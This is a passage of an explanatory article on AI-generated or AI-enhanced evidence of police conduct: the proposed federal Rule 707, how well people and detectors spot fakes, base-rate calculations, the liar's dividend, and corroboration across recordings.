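At trial, lawyers are concerned with whether the jury should hear about the match at all. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets experts testify only if their methods are reliable. The rule clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the judicial committee that drafts the evidence rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026): face-recognition testimony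 from someone who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

The committee published a new Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026. The May text applies when a party offers a product of AI without an expert, and the same conclusion would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. Its main provisions are:

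- The party must show that the output will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.
- This ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In "exceptional circumstances" the court may accept other proof.
- The party must give the other side reasonable notice.
- The rule does not cover facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.
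- AI means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans.

The accompanying note suggests that courts examine whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and what records it keeps and deletes. For a face match, courts would then look at the candidate list, and a system that had discarded it would be harder to defend.

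Critics disagreed about whether the proposed Rule 707 was necessary. The Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, and the American Bar Association called the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). At a January 2026 hearing, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked the ACLU's Lauren Yu why a defence lawyer couldn't simply object to a lay witness. Yu replied that the ACLU would object but wanted a rule that left judges no choice. Shapiro answered that a judge who thought face recognition too commonplace to need an expert would also decide that Rule 707 did not apply (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Hearing Transcript*, 2026).

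Shapiro's objection still applies to the May text, which depends on the same comparison with Rule 702. But if a judge applied the rule, the text would make it harder to admit a match on an officer's word. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, rejected the fear that the rule would allow AI evidence without experts, writing that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

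Other critics wanted different wording. The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of "simple scientific instruments". The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, objected that this wording covered technology other than AI and that the exception was poorly defined. WLF (2026) also warned that courts might admit a program's output merely because it was more likely than not that the program wasn't hallucinating. A lawyer for the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that parties would need experts for the electronic logs of truck drivers' hours. The committee dropped both phrases in May.

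The ACLU thought an expert should always be required, because officers can usually say only that they used a tool as they were trained to. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, worried that a strict requirement would become outdated if AI systems could one day verify themselves, and mentioned the expense for plaintiffs. The allowance for exceptional circumstances is a compromise between these positions.

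Rule 707 would cover only a small part of police AI use even if it took effect. The federal evidence rules do not govern applications for arrest warrants or grand-jury hearings, and most American prosecutions take place in state courts with their own rules. Police often describe a face match as a lead and never show it to a jury. Williams had no trial, and the rule would not have prevented his arrest. It could matter more in the situation Yu raised, where someone sues over an arrest and the government offers the match to show that it had probable cause.

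The committee decided in May not to publish the new text, and to ask technical experts about it in the autumn. At that point a rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and also discussed deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. A new draft would need the parent committee's approval before publication. For now, if the officer who ran the software presents the match in court, the defendant has to persuade the judge that the existing rules require an expert.

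## Fake recordings of the police and how well they are caught

Records from inside a police force can fill the gaps in a bystander's video, but they help little if nobody can tell whether the video is real. False footage of the police comes in four kinds: video made entirely by an AI generator, real recordings that someone has partly altered, recordings to which enhancement software has added detail the camera never captured, and genuine recordings with false captions.

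### Four kinds of false footage

Seven weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, a TikTok user uploaded an entirely AI-generated clip of masked men marked "Police" walking around a polling station and watching people vote. TikTok showed a tag saying that the creator had labelled it as AI-generated. Two days later, an X user shared it with the caption "This is Trump's version of Midterm Election 2026". According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), the site's staff found the labelled original, searched for news reports of such an incident and found none. They also ran the clip through a commercial detector, Hive Moderation, which rated it 100% likely to be AI-generated.

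A fake body-camera video of an arrest lost its label in much the same way. In February 2026 a YouTube channel posted a 33-minute story in which immigration agents arrest a federal judge, Nadine Achebe Coleman, at a farmers' market. A disclaimer said that AI had recreated some scenes. In November a TikTok account posted a four-minute version without the disclaimer, and a Threads user reposted it in anger. In another *Fact Check* (2026), Lead Stories pointed out that the official directory of federal judges lists nobody by that name. Hive's tool rated a ten-second excerpt 99% likely to be AI-generated, but the directory alone was enough to disprove the story. The YouTube channel has posted other invented body-camera videos in which officers lose their careers after arresting or harassing Black veterans, judges and prosecutors.

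In one arrest photograph, AI made Nekima Levy Armstrong appear to cry. Federal agents had arrested Levy Armstrong, a civil-rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. The White House posted the altered picture on 22 January 2026, although Steinberg, the Star Tribune reporter, attributed it to the Department of Homeland Security. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had posted a version of the same photograph earlier that day in which Levy Armstrong's face was calm. A White House official responded to the criticism by saying that "the memes will continue".

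People could expose that alteration because the government had published both versions. If only one bystander films an arrest and someone alters a copy, the public may have nothing to compare the altered copy with until the bystander comes forward.

Enhancement is harder to judge because the person doing it often means to help. The software enlarges or sharpens an image by estimating the missing detail. If it enlarges a frame eight times in each direction, every original pixel becomes 64, and the software has to estimate nearly all of them. After Renee Good's death, people asked chatbots, including Grok, to remove the mask from the agent in the footage. The software invented a face, and people online named the agent as Steve Grove. They falsely accused two men with that name, the publisher of the Star Tribune and a gun shop owner in Missouri. Hany Farid told NPR that no technique could accurately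 reconstruct a face when half of it was covered.

Enhancement can also damage true evidence. Days after federal officers killed Alex Pretti, Senator Dick Durbin displayed an AI-enhanced still of the killing on the Senate floor, in which one of the officers had no head. Durbin's office said that staff had not realised this and regretted the mistake. Several people had filmed the killing. A detector that flagged the still would have been right about the image, but a viewer could easily have concluded that the scene never took place.

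Genuine footage misleads people when someone gives it a false caption. During the protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, Senator Ted Cruz reposted a video of burning police cars as though it were current, but it was from the 2020 protests after George Floyd's death. That October, the Washington Post reported that the Department of Homeland Security had also used old footage, or footage from other places, in videos about its recent operations. Searching for earlier copies of a clip will often catch this.

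Fabricated recordings can deceive law enforcement too. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential informant who gave the US government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to produce an indictment in Texas. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed and gave no reason on the docket. The fabrication was disclosed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught it, and nobody has established that the informant used AI.

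### A test with 1,400 photographs

The most relevant test of whether people can spot fake evidence uses still photographs. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 genuine pictures of things like dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, the kind people submit in civil disputes. An AI model described each picture, and six image generators each produced a new picture from the description. The researchers call the resulting set of 200 originals and 1,200 fakes SLED-1400.

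They then asked 136 adults without forensic training to judge 20 pictures each, half of them genuine. Participants could answer real, synthetic or unsure, and rated their confidence. Excluding "unsure" answers, participants were right 64.8% of the time. They missed 34.6% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs.

Participants caught 93.0% of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, about the rate expected from guessing. The quickest fifth of answers were 72.0% correct and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longest on the pictures they found hardest. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than speed, since participants who said they were completely certain were right 82% of the time.

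Mistaking genuine pictures for fakes matters most for citizen documentation. Participants called 51.3% of the real receipts fake, and their written reasons included creases, warped paper and crooked text, which are ordinary in a photograph of a receipt. Bystander video often has flaws too, such as blur, bad light or a hand across the lens, and viewers who have learned that AI makes mistakes may take these flaws as proof of forgery.

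Tan and colleagues also gave all 1,400 pictures to four general-purpose AI models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. None of them called a genuine photograph fake, but on average they caught only 44.1% of the fakes, and 5.9% of those made with Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They were usually close to maximum confidence even when wrong.

Asking several AI models for a second opinion helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. All four models missed 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 10% expected from independent errors, because they tended to find the same pictures hard. People made different errors, although they and the models both went wrong on 15.2% of the pictures. One participant rejected a fake picture of burnt toast with fresh diced tomatoes because nobody would serve burnt food like that, while all four models called it real. Similarly, a resident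 who knows the street, or a former officer who knows the uniform, might notice something in an arrest video that software would miss.

Several features of the study limit what it can say about police video:

- It used still pictures of objects, with no people struggling and no movement or sound.
- Participants knew that some pictures were fake, and half of the pictures they saw were. Someone scrolling through a feed has no such warning.
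- Participants could not zoom in, and they had none of the testimony or other exhibits that a court would have.
- They wrote 98% of their comments in Chinese, so they are not a cross-section of American jurors.
- The AI companies have since released newer models, which may be better at judging pictures and at faking them.

### Tests of software and of video

Three programs built specifically to detect fakes did even worse in the same study, catching none, 1.2% and 9.2% of them. But all three were years older than the image generators, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best commercial products work.

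In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) of the Alan Turing Institute tested newer tools, including the Hive detector that Lead Stories used. Ali compared 2,000 pictures that X users attributed to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in the week after its release in April 2026 with 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. On a sample of 400 pictures, half of them genuine, Hive caught 84% of the fakes and flagged none of the genuine photographs.

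Hive had an advantage because its developers had apparently already trained it on GPT-Image-2, which its output could name as an image's source. Three freely available detectors had no such training. The most accurate of them caught 79.1% of the fakes in the full set and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the genuine photographs. Another caught 85.0% but wrongly flagged 16.8%.

Ali then counted a picture as fake only if at least two of the three free detectors flagged it. The share of genuine photographs wrongly flagged fell to 1.7%, and the detectors caught 69.5% of the fakes. When he required all three to agree, they flagged no genuine photographs but caught only 6.5% of the fakes. Agreement between tools is therefore good evidence that a picture is fake, but disagreement is weak evidence either way. The genuine photographs were at least twelve years old, so error rates could be higher for pictures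 from modern phones, which process every image heavily.

Video is harder to test, and the results are mostly worse. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes and found an average accuracy of 57% on video, which is not clearly better than guessing given the margin of error. Viewers in Shykula's and Sarfraz's studies did slightly better, at about 64% and 60%. Those results are close to the one for SLED-1400, though the material was quite different.

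*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested software on fakes that had circulated online, using 45 hours of video from social media and from users of a detection website. On a standard measure of how well a tool separates real from fake, freely available video detectors scored about 50% lower on this material than on older academic test sets. The best commercial video detector was right about 78% of the time, and the researchers estimated that trained forensic analysts would reach about 90%. The clips dated from 2024, before generators could produce realistic scenes with matching sound. One detector scored no better than chance on Shykula and colleagues' newer set, which suggests that the gap has not closed.

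None of these tests used genuine bystander footage of police, so it is unknown how often a detector would flag such footage as fake. That rate may be the most important number for people who film the police.

### Why half the alarms can be false

When Hive's tool rates a clip 99% likely to be AI-generated, the actual chance that the clip is fake may differ, because it also depends on how common fakes are among the clips people check.

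Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips of police conduct and 50 of them are fake. Its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips.

- Of the 50 fakes, it flags 45 and misses 5.
- Of the 950 genuine clips, it flags 5%, which is 47.5, or about 48.
- It therefore flags about 93 clips, and slightly more than half of them are genuine.

The detector is still useful. A clip has a 5% chance of being fake before the check, and afterwards the chance is 49% if it was flagged and about 0.6% if it wasn't. The newsroom could reasonably use the score to decide which clips to investigate first, but if it threw out everything the detector flagged, it would lose 48 genuine recordings along with 45 fakes.

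The proportion of flagged clips that are really fake depends heavily on how common fakes are. If 1% of all the clips were fake, only about 15% of the flagged clips would be, and if half were fake, about 95% would be. Nobody has measured the share of fakes among recordings of the police. Farid's estimate to CBS News that half of widely viewed online content is fake covers all subjects, so it doesn't show that the 95% figure applies to these recordings. The share may also jump after a famous shooting, when people start making fakes of it.

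The table applies the same calculation to error rates that researchers have measured, still assuming that 50 clips in 1,000 are fake. Two rows give a range because testers found no wrongly flagged pictures, and Ali notes that finding no errors in 200 pictures is statistically consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.83%.

| Who or what judged | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Fakes flagged, of 50 | Genuine flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
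|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues' viewers, on video | 52.6% | 24.0% | 26 | 228 | 10% |
| Tan and colleagues' participants, on photographs | 65.4% | 35.8% | 33 | 340 | 9% |
| Tan and colleagues' four AI models, on average | 44.1% | none of 200 | 22 | 0 to 17 | 56% to 100% |
| The most accurate free detector that Ali tested | 79.1% | 5.5% | 40 | 52 | 43% |
| Two of Ali's three free detectors agreeing | 69.5% | 1.7% | 35 | 16 | 69% |
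| Hive, on pictures | 84.0% | none of 200 | 42 | 0 to 17 | 71% to 100% |

All but the first row come from photographs, and the rates for arrest footage could be very different. Even so, the viewers and participants would be wrong about nine times in ten when they called a clip fake. A police spokesman who cites hundreds of comments saying that a video "looks like AI" has therefore given very little evidence that it is fake. The software does better mainly because it flags fewer genuine pictures as fake. If 5% of clips were fake, cutting the illustrative detector's false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct flags from 49% to 83%. Raising its catch rate from 90% to 100% would raise that share only to 51%.

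Other information about a clip can matter more than its detector score. The creator of the polling-station clip had labelled it as AI-generated, and the arrested judge did not exist. These facts made each clip almost certainly fake, so the high scores only confirmed it. An unlabelled clip from a named witness at a known address is much less likely to be fake to begin with, so the same high score should carry less weight.

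### What OpenAI and Meta told the rule-makers

The evidence rules committee opened its Boston meeting on 15 October 2026 with a panel on deepfakes that included staff from two companies whose models make synthetic media. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she does not believe there will be a scientific method for detecting them. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said that people cannot tell media made by recent models from authentic material.

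Norder's statement fits the evidence for the best generators, but people still caught most of the fakes from weaker ones. Anderson's statement is a prediction that goes further than the data. Hive caught 84% of the fake pictures made with OpenAI's own generator days after its release. This shows that detection still worked for one product in spring 2026, but not whether detectors will keep up.

Anderson and Norder know the technology well, but both also work on its main alternative, labelling. Anderson's job includes tracking where AI content comes from, and Norder has worked on watermarks for Meta's generated media. But Anderson said that labelling has limits too, because each company runs its own watermarking system, there is no universal way to check them all, and these systems would never be completely reliable.

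Farid, who was on the same panel, accepts part of the companies' case. In July 2026 he said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). But he also co-founded GetReal Security, which sells detection, so his own work depends on examiners still being able to find signs of fakery. V.S. Subrahmanian, another panellist, runs a laboratory at Northwestern University that built a system where journalists can submit suspect media. The system combines many detectors with human analysts and information about the context.

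These experts and Anderson differ partly over what counts as detection. A detector that returns a score looks for statistical traces of the generators it was trained on, whereas a forensic examiner can also test whether a scene is physically possible. In work published in 2022, Farid examined whether shadows and converging lines in generated images obeyed the geometry of a real scene, and found errors that viewers tend to overlook. An examiner can explain such an error to a jury, but a score is difficult to explain. Generators may learn to get the geometry right, though, and a dark, shaky clip of an arrest may contain few straight lines to measure.

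The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted, but not approved, a Rule 901(c) that would require a party who calls an item a deepfake to first produce evidence that it is one. If Anderson proves right, that evidence would have to come from a source other than the picture itself, as it did when the fact-checkers looked up the judge.

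## The liar's dividend

Outside court, anyone can call a recording a deepfake without producing evidence. A police spokesman can tell reporters that a genuine clip looks AI-generated and take no further questions. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of such a lie the liar's dividend. They argue that as people learn convincing fakes are common, denials of genuine footage become plausible, and the person in the footage is less likely to answer for what it shows.

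People who look for footage of immigration agents are likely to come across fakes. DW, the German broadcaster, has debunked AI-made TikTok clips of agents in a university classroom and at a high-school soccer match.

Chesney and Citron pointed out that the better the public understands deepfakes, the more believable a false denial becomes. Some viewers doubt genuine footage before anyone denies it. Shykula and colleagues tested viewers on three sets of videos, including two older sets whose fakes were much easier to spot. Viewers wrongly called between 24% and 27% of the genuine clips fake in all three sets, so better fakes had not made them more suspicious of real footage. But someone who falsely denied a real video could still expect about one viewer in four to think it was fake already. All of these viewers were student volunteers, and half the clips they saw were fake.

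The third step is the weakest, because it depends on whom the officer has to convince. A police chief who knows which officers were on the street that night is harder to fool than a stranger online. But a denial can help the officer without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, notes that a commander who calls a video fake may delay the case and force the other side into expensive disputes between experts. A family that wants a police complaint investigated may not be able to afford an expert.

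The officer may not have to lie personally. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* extends the definition of the liar's dividend to supporters of the accused, who can raise the doubt on that person's behalf.

Chesney and Citron also described a riskier tactic, in which the accused produces altered footage that seems to contradict the accusation. They thought the risk was lower when nobody else was likely to have the skill to expose the fraud. Police forces have an advantage here because they hold the originals of their own video and often release copies months later.

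### How much a denial should count

An officer's denial is evidence that a recording is fake, and its weight depends on how often officers deny genuine recordings. Let *f* be the share of clips of apparent police misconduct that are fake, and *d* the chance that an officer denies a genuine one. Assume for now that officers always deny the fakes.

Suppose there are 1,000 clips, with *f* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.2. Officers deny all 200 fakes and 160 of the 800 genuine clips. That makes 360 denials, and 160 of the denied clips, or 44%, are genuine. The general formula is:

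chance that a denied clip is genuine = (1 − *f*)*d* / ((1 − *f*)*d* + *f*)

| Share of clips that are fake | Chance a clip is genuine, before any denial | After a denial, if officers deny 20% of genuine clips | After a denial, if officers deny 80% of genuine clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 95% | 79% | 94% |
| 20% | 80% | 44% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 44% |

A denial matters little when fakes are rare. If 1% of clips are fake and officers seldom lie, an officer's denial lowers the chance that a clip is genuine from 99% to 95%. If 20% are fake, the same denial lowers it from 80% to 44%. The denial carries more weight in the second case only because other people have made more fakes, since officers are equally honest in both.

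Denials lose most of their effect when officers make them routinely. If officers deny 80% of genuine clips, a denial lowers the chance that a clip is genuine only from 80% to 76%. Fakes still create doubt on their own, since one clip in five is fake.

When police falsely deny genuine clips, honest officers are less likely to be believed. In March 2026 a 26-second clip circulated in the Philippines of a man in police uniform shouting at the staff of a fast-food restaurant. The national police warned that it was fake, and VERA Files' *Clip of police officer losing temper at fast food counter AI-GENERATED* (2026) confirmed that it was. If 20% of clips are fake and police deny all of those, a denial has a 56% chance of being true when police also deny 20% of genuine clips, but only a 24% chance when they deny 80%.

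In the model, guilty officers also have a reason to deny genuine clips. If officers always deny fakes, then silence amounts to admitting that a clip is genuine. An officer who loses nothing by lying will therefore lie, and *d* will rise until denials carry no information. The consequences of being caught prevent this.

Many fakes show masked or invented officers, so no real person is in a position to deny them. If officers deny only half the fakes, rather than all of them as the example assumes, a denial is weaker evidence of fakery, and the probability that a denied video is real rises from 44% to 62%.

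A version of the model by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, leaves out the denial and adds a detector. They assume the detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If 30% of recordings are fake and none carries a signed history, a recording that passes the detector has an 88% chance of being genuine. Adding a denial from an officer who denies 20% of genuine clips cuts this to 60%. A clean result from a mediocre detector helps, but a denial can still undo much of that benefit.

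Real viewers have to guess *f* and *d*. Someone who accepts Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake would be in the bottom row of the table, whatever the true share among police videos. People may also guess differently depending on whether they like the officer. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that voters mostly do not update their beliefs as the formula requires. On their account, the main harm may be that people gain an excuse to reject genuine recordings they already wanted to reject.

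### Experiments on false denials

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely claimed that the story or video was not genuine. One version of the statement stressed how hard it has become to tell what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

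Among people who had only read about the remark, the lie raised support for the politician across the four experiments, by 0.17 standard deviations in the first version and 0.21 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists often call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

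The tactic mostly failed on people who had watched the remark on video. Two of the experiments tested this, with 3,467 people in their video groups. The appeal to uncertainty had no significant effect in either experiment, and blaming opponents worked only in the second, where it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

That exception may be a sign of what has happened since. In the second video experiment, in November 2022, only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in February 2021. But it also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different survey company to recruit people, so Schiff and colleagues could not say which difference mattered. Both experiments predate cheap public tools for making realistic clips with sound.

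The other results make it less clear that deepfakes gave liars something new. In one experiment, a claim of misinformation did better than an apology but not significantly better than a plain denial, which officers could always make. In another, which used only text, the lie reduced the share of people who believed the politician had made the remark from 44% to about 35%. Earlier experiments that measured belief with vaguer questions had found no clear effect. Some participants may have supported the politician more without changing their minds about what he had said.

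A later experiment did find a dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They told participants to imagine that someone on social media had said the politician was drunk, then gave them an invented statement that either called the video a deepfake or apologized. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

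This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lie was compared with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk. The gap of more than a point therefore combines any gain from lying with any loss from confessing. Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence when they tested video, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. In an exploratory analysis, Grohmann and colleagues attributed only about a sixth of the gap to participants' greater belief that the video was fake.

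Their participants' doubts about the video itself may matter more. People rated how far the clip had been technically manipulated, from 1 (not at all) to 7, with 4 meaning undecided. For one politician, the average was 5.21 after the deepfake claim and 4.09 after the apology. On average, then, people were undecided about a genuine video even when they thought its subject had admitted that it was true. The clip showed slurred speech, which can look like a generator's mistake, so viewers might doubt other footage less.

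There seems to be no published experiment in which a police officer calls a bystander's video fake. The politicians' remarks and slurred speeches in existing experiments were also much milder than a shooting or a beating. Graphic footage might be harder to deny, although people who trust the police may be more eager for a reason to reject it.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited and comes from a different setting. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied replies on X to Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who falsely claimed in July 2023 that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Of 105 popular comments, about two (1.9%) accepted his claim, and 91.4% expressed distrust of it. In March 2024 an Israeli presenter posted an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, and 9.4% of 106 popular comments expressed trust in it. The commenters may not represent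 people who only read the comments.

Some of Ardol's critics pointed to technical details, such as insider jokes and voices talking over each other, which they thought AI could not yet produce. That argument was fair in 2023 but would be weak against the generators of late 2026. Others simply distrusted him. If people judge a denial by who makes it, a police force with a good reputation could get away with a lie that people would not believe from a force with a bad reputation.

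### Who calls genuine footage fake

Clear cases of a police force falsely calling a bystander's video AI-made are hard to find. Adam Rose, who studies digital evidence at the Starling Lab, wrote in Poynter (2026) that "even police have learned they can dismiss photos and videos as fake", but his article gives no example involving police.

After Spanish police used force against people during Catalonia's independence referendum in 2017, the foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012". Schiff and colleagues treat this as an attempt to discredit the evidence. Dastis's claim was about old photos rather than AI fakes, which shows that officials could use this tactic before deepfakes were common.

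Police have also wrongly dismissed a video as fake in a case that had nothing to do with their own conduct. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of a high-school cheerleader vaping, but video experts later found no sign that anyone had manipulated the footage. The officer who made the arrest said he had relied on his "naked eye". He had little to gain from dismissing the video, so this looks like an honest error. But an accusation from the police carries authority even when nobody has tested the file.

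Ordinary social media users deny genuine footage much more openly, whether it makes officers or the people they confront look bad. Days after federal officers killed Alex Pretti, a video surfaced of an earlier confrontation in which he appeared to kick a federal vehicle. Rose reported that many people in the replies insisted it was AI-made. LatestLY's *Did Alex Pretti Kick US Federal Vehicle?* reports that fact-checkers, including Snopes, rated that claim false after matching the location and comparing the clip with footage from other witnesses. The video was awkward for people defending Pretti, so some of the doubters were probably critics of the officers.

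Official footage attracts the same suspicion. In July 2026, an X user called a video of a transgender student's arrest fake. Payne (2026), in *Video Of Trans Florida Student Is NOT Fake, AI-Generated Or Staged*, traced it to University of Central Florida police body cameras. The police had the original, but a bystander who has posted a clip anonymously cannot settle the question as easily without coming forward.

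The best count of such denials covers all subjects worldwide. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human-rights abuses on video, runs a group of experts who examine suspected deepfakes for journalists and fact-checkers. Its director, Sam Gregory, said in WITNESS's post on the *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) that a third of the group's cases involve people denying that a real event occurred. People send the group the cases they can't resolve themselves, so the proportion among all disputed videos could be much lower.

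WITNESS staff members Wojciak and anlen (2025) wrote in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that the mislabelling of authentic content was growing faster than the use of AI to manipulate it. They gave no figures. They also explained why a false denial is easy to make and hard to rebut. An expert may need to find only one sign of generation to show that a clip is fake, while showing that a clip is genuine takes deeper technical analysis, several kinds of verification and knowledge of the place.

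Even experts cannot always tell whether a recording is real. In Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?*, Gregory described a politician who dismissed genuine recordings as AI-made, and the group established that he was wrong. In another case, a military leader seemed to be calling over a walkie-talkie for the bombing of civilians. The experts could not determine whether that recording was real, so if it was, doubt alone protected him.

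### Why police cases may be scarce

The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that police rarely dismiss real video as fake. Nobody keeps a register of these false denials, and an officer may make one in an internal interview that never becomes public. Successful denials are also missing from the known cases, because people still think those clips are fake.

There are nevertheless good reasons to expect few such lies. Suppose an officer gains *B* if a false denial holds and loses *C* if someone disproves it. The officer benefits on average from lying only if the chance of exposure is below *B* / (*B* + *C*), which is 20% when the loss is four times the gain. On a busy American street, that chance is usually much higher, because other people may have filmed, the officer's own camera may have been running, and dispatch records show who was there. An officer who repeats the lie under oath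 also risks a perjury charge.

An officer's false claim that a video is AI-generated is more likely to succeed when only one person filmed, the officers wore masks and no body camera was on. Officers also have more reason to make such a claim if the consequences of being caught are milder. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* likewise examines what encourages or deters false claims of AI by politicians, and how to make those claims less effective. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a fact-check wiped out the small gain a politician got from lying, but it came straight after the lie. A correction about a police video may take days to reach people.

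### Disputing what the footage means

It is usually safer for officers to accept that a video is genuine and dispute what it means than to call it fake. Lawyers for the officers who beat Rodney King did this by presenting each blow as a response to his movements, and Michael Slager did it by testifying about what happened before the filming began. In the immigration cases of 2025 and 2026, federal officials repeated or revised their accounts of the filmed events but did not call the bystanders' footage fake in any of the reported statements.

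An officer can claim that a video is fake or that it leaves out what happened just before. The person who filmed can answer the first claim with the original file, a second recording or testimony. Authenticating the clip doesn't answer the second claim, so the other side has to find earlier footage, witnesses or an expert on police policy. At Derek Chauvin's trial, prosecutors relied on the police chief's testimony about policy.

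American law also gives officers a reason to defend their use of force rather than call the video fake. Courts judge force by what a reasonable officer would have done, so an officer who admits kneeling on a man can still argue that it was lawful. An officer who calls the video fake gives up that argument for as long as he maintains the denial, and he damages his credibility if he later says the force was justified.

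People disputed what a video means before AI, and such objections are harder to disprove than a claim that the video is fake. Almost every clip starts too late or leaves something out of the frame, so "the video doesn't show the whole story" is nearly always true. An officer can say it without knowing what other footage exists, which makes it a better choice than claiming the video is AI-generated for anyone who expects more footage to appear.

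Viewers make the same two kinds of argument. When Mohamed sorted people's reasons for distrusting the fake recording of Sudan's army chief, only 10.3% concerned AI. Another 16.4% treated the recording as genuine and rejected the presenter's account of it. One commenter argued that it was better for the army to use the buildings the general seemed to be talking about, because they stood near military sites. If people will excuse a speech the general never gave, many will also defend an officer whose conduct they can see, even after the video is proved genuine.

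An officer can also say that a clip is real but edited, which is often partly true. Wojciak and anlen describe a video that appeared as evidence against protesters in the country of Georgia. Detection software flagged it as AI because it had blurred sections and a red circle marking an important detail, but experts concluded that these were ordinary edits. A bystander who blurs other people's faces to protect them, or circles an officer's hand, could give the officer's lawyer a similar reason to challenge the clip. Keeping an untouched copy lets the bystander show exactly what changed.

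## Checking one recording against others

An untouched original lets a bystander prove what she edited, but a doubter can still say the original is fake. A matching recording by a stranger across the street makes hers harder to dismiss, because the doubter has to explain how two people who don't know each other made false videos that agree. Investigators call this corroboration, or support from sources independent of the recording. Similarly, Ristovska told CU Boulder after watching the first clip of Renee Good's death that "no single video can speak for itself."

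### What a second and third clip add

Suppose a reporter hears that an officer hit a handcuffed man and, before seeing any footage, puts the odds that it happened at 1 to 10. Then a clip appears that is five times as likely to exist if the blow happened as if it didn't. The reporter should multiply the odds by five:

1/10 × 5 = 1/2, or 1 to 2, which is a 33% chance.

If two more people filmed the blow independently, and each clip favours the event just as strongly, the reporter multiplies by five twice more:

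1/10 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 12.5, or 12.5 to 1, which is a 93% chance.

If the two extra clips are copies of the first upload, they add no evidence. Anyone could have made them once the first was online, whether or not the blow happened, so the chance that it did stays at 33%. A viewer who sees all three may still feel nearly certain that it happened.

Clips also need to come from different viewpoints. Three strangers filming from the same stretch of pavement are unlikely to have faked anything together, but a parked van may hide the officer's hands from all of them. Their matching clips would then be good evidence that the scene took place but would reveal little about what the officer did with their hands.

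### From the first upload to the log

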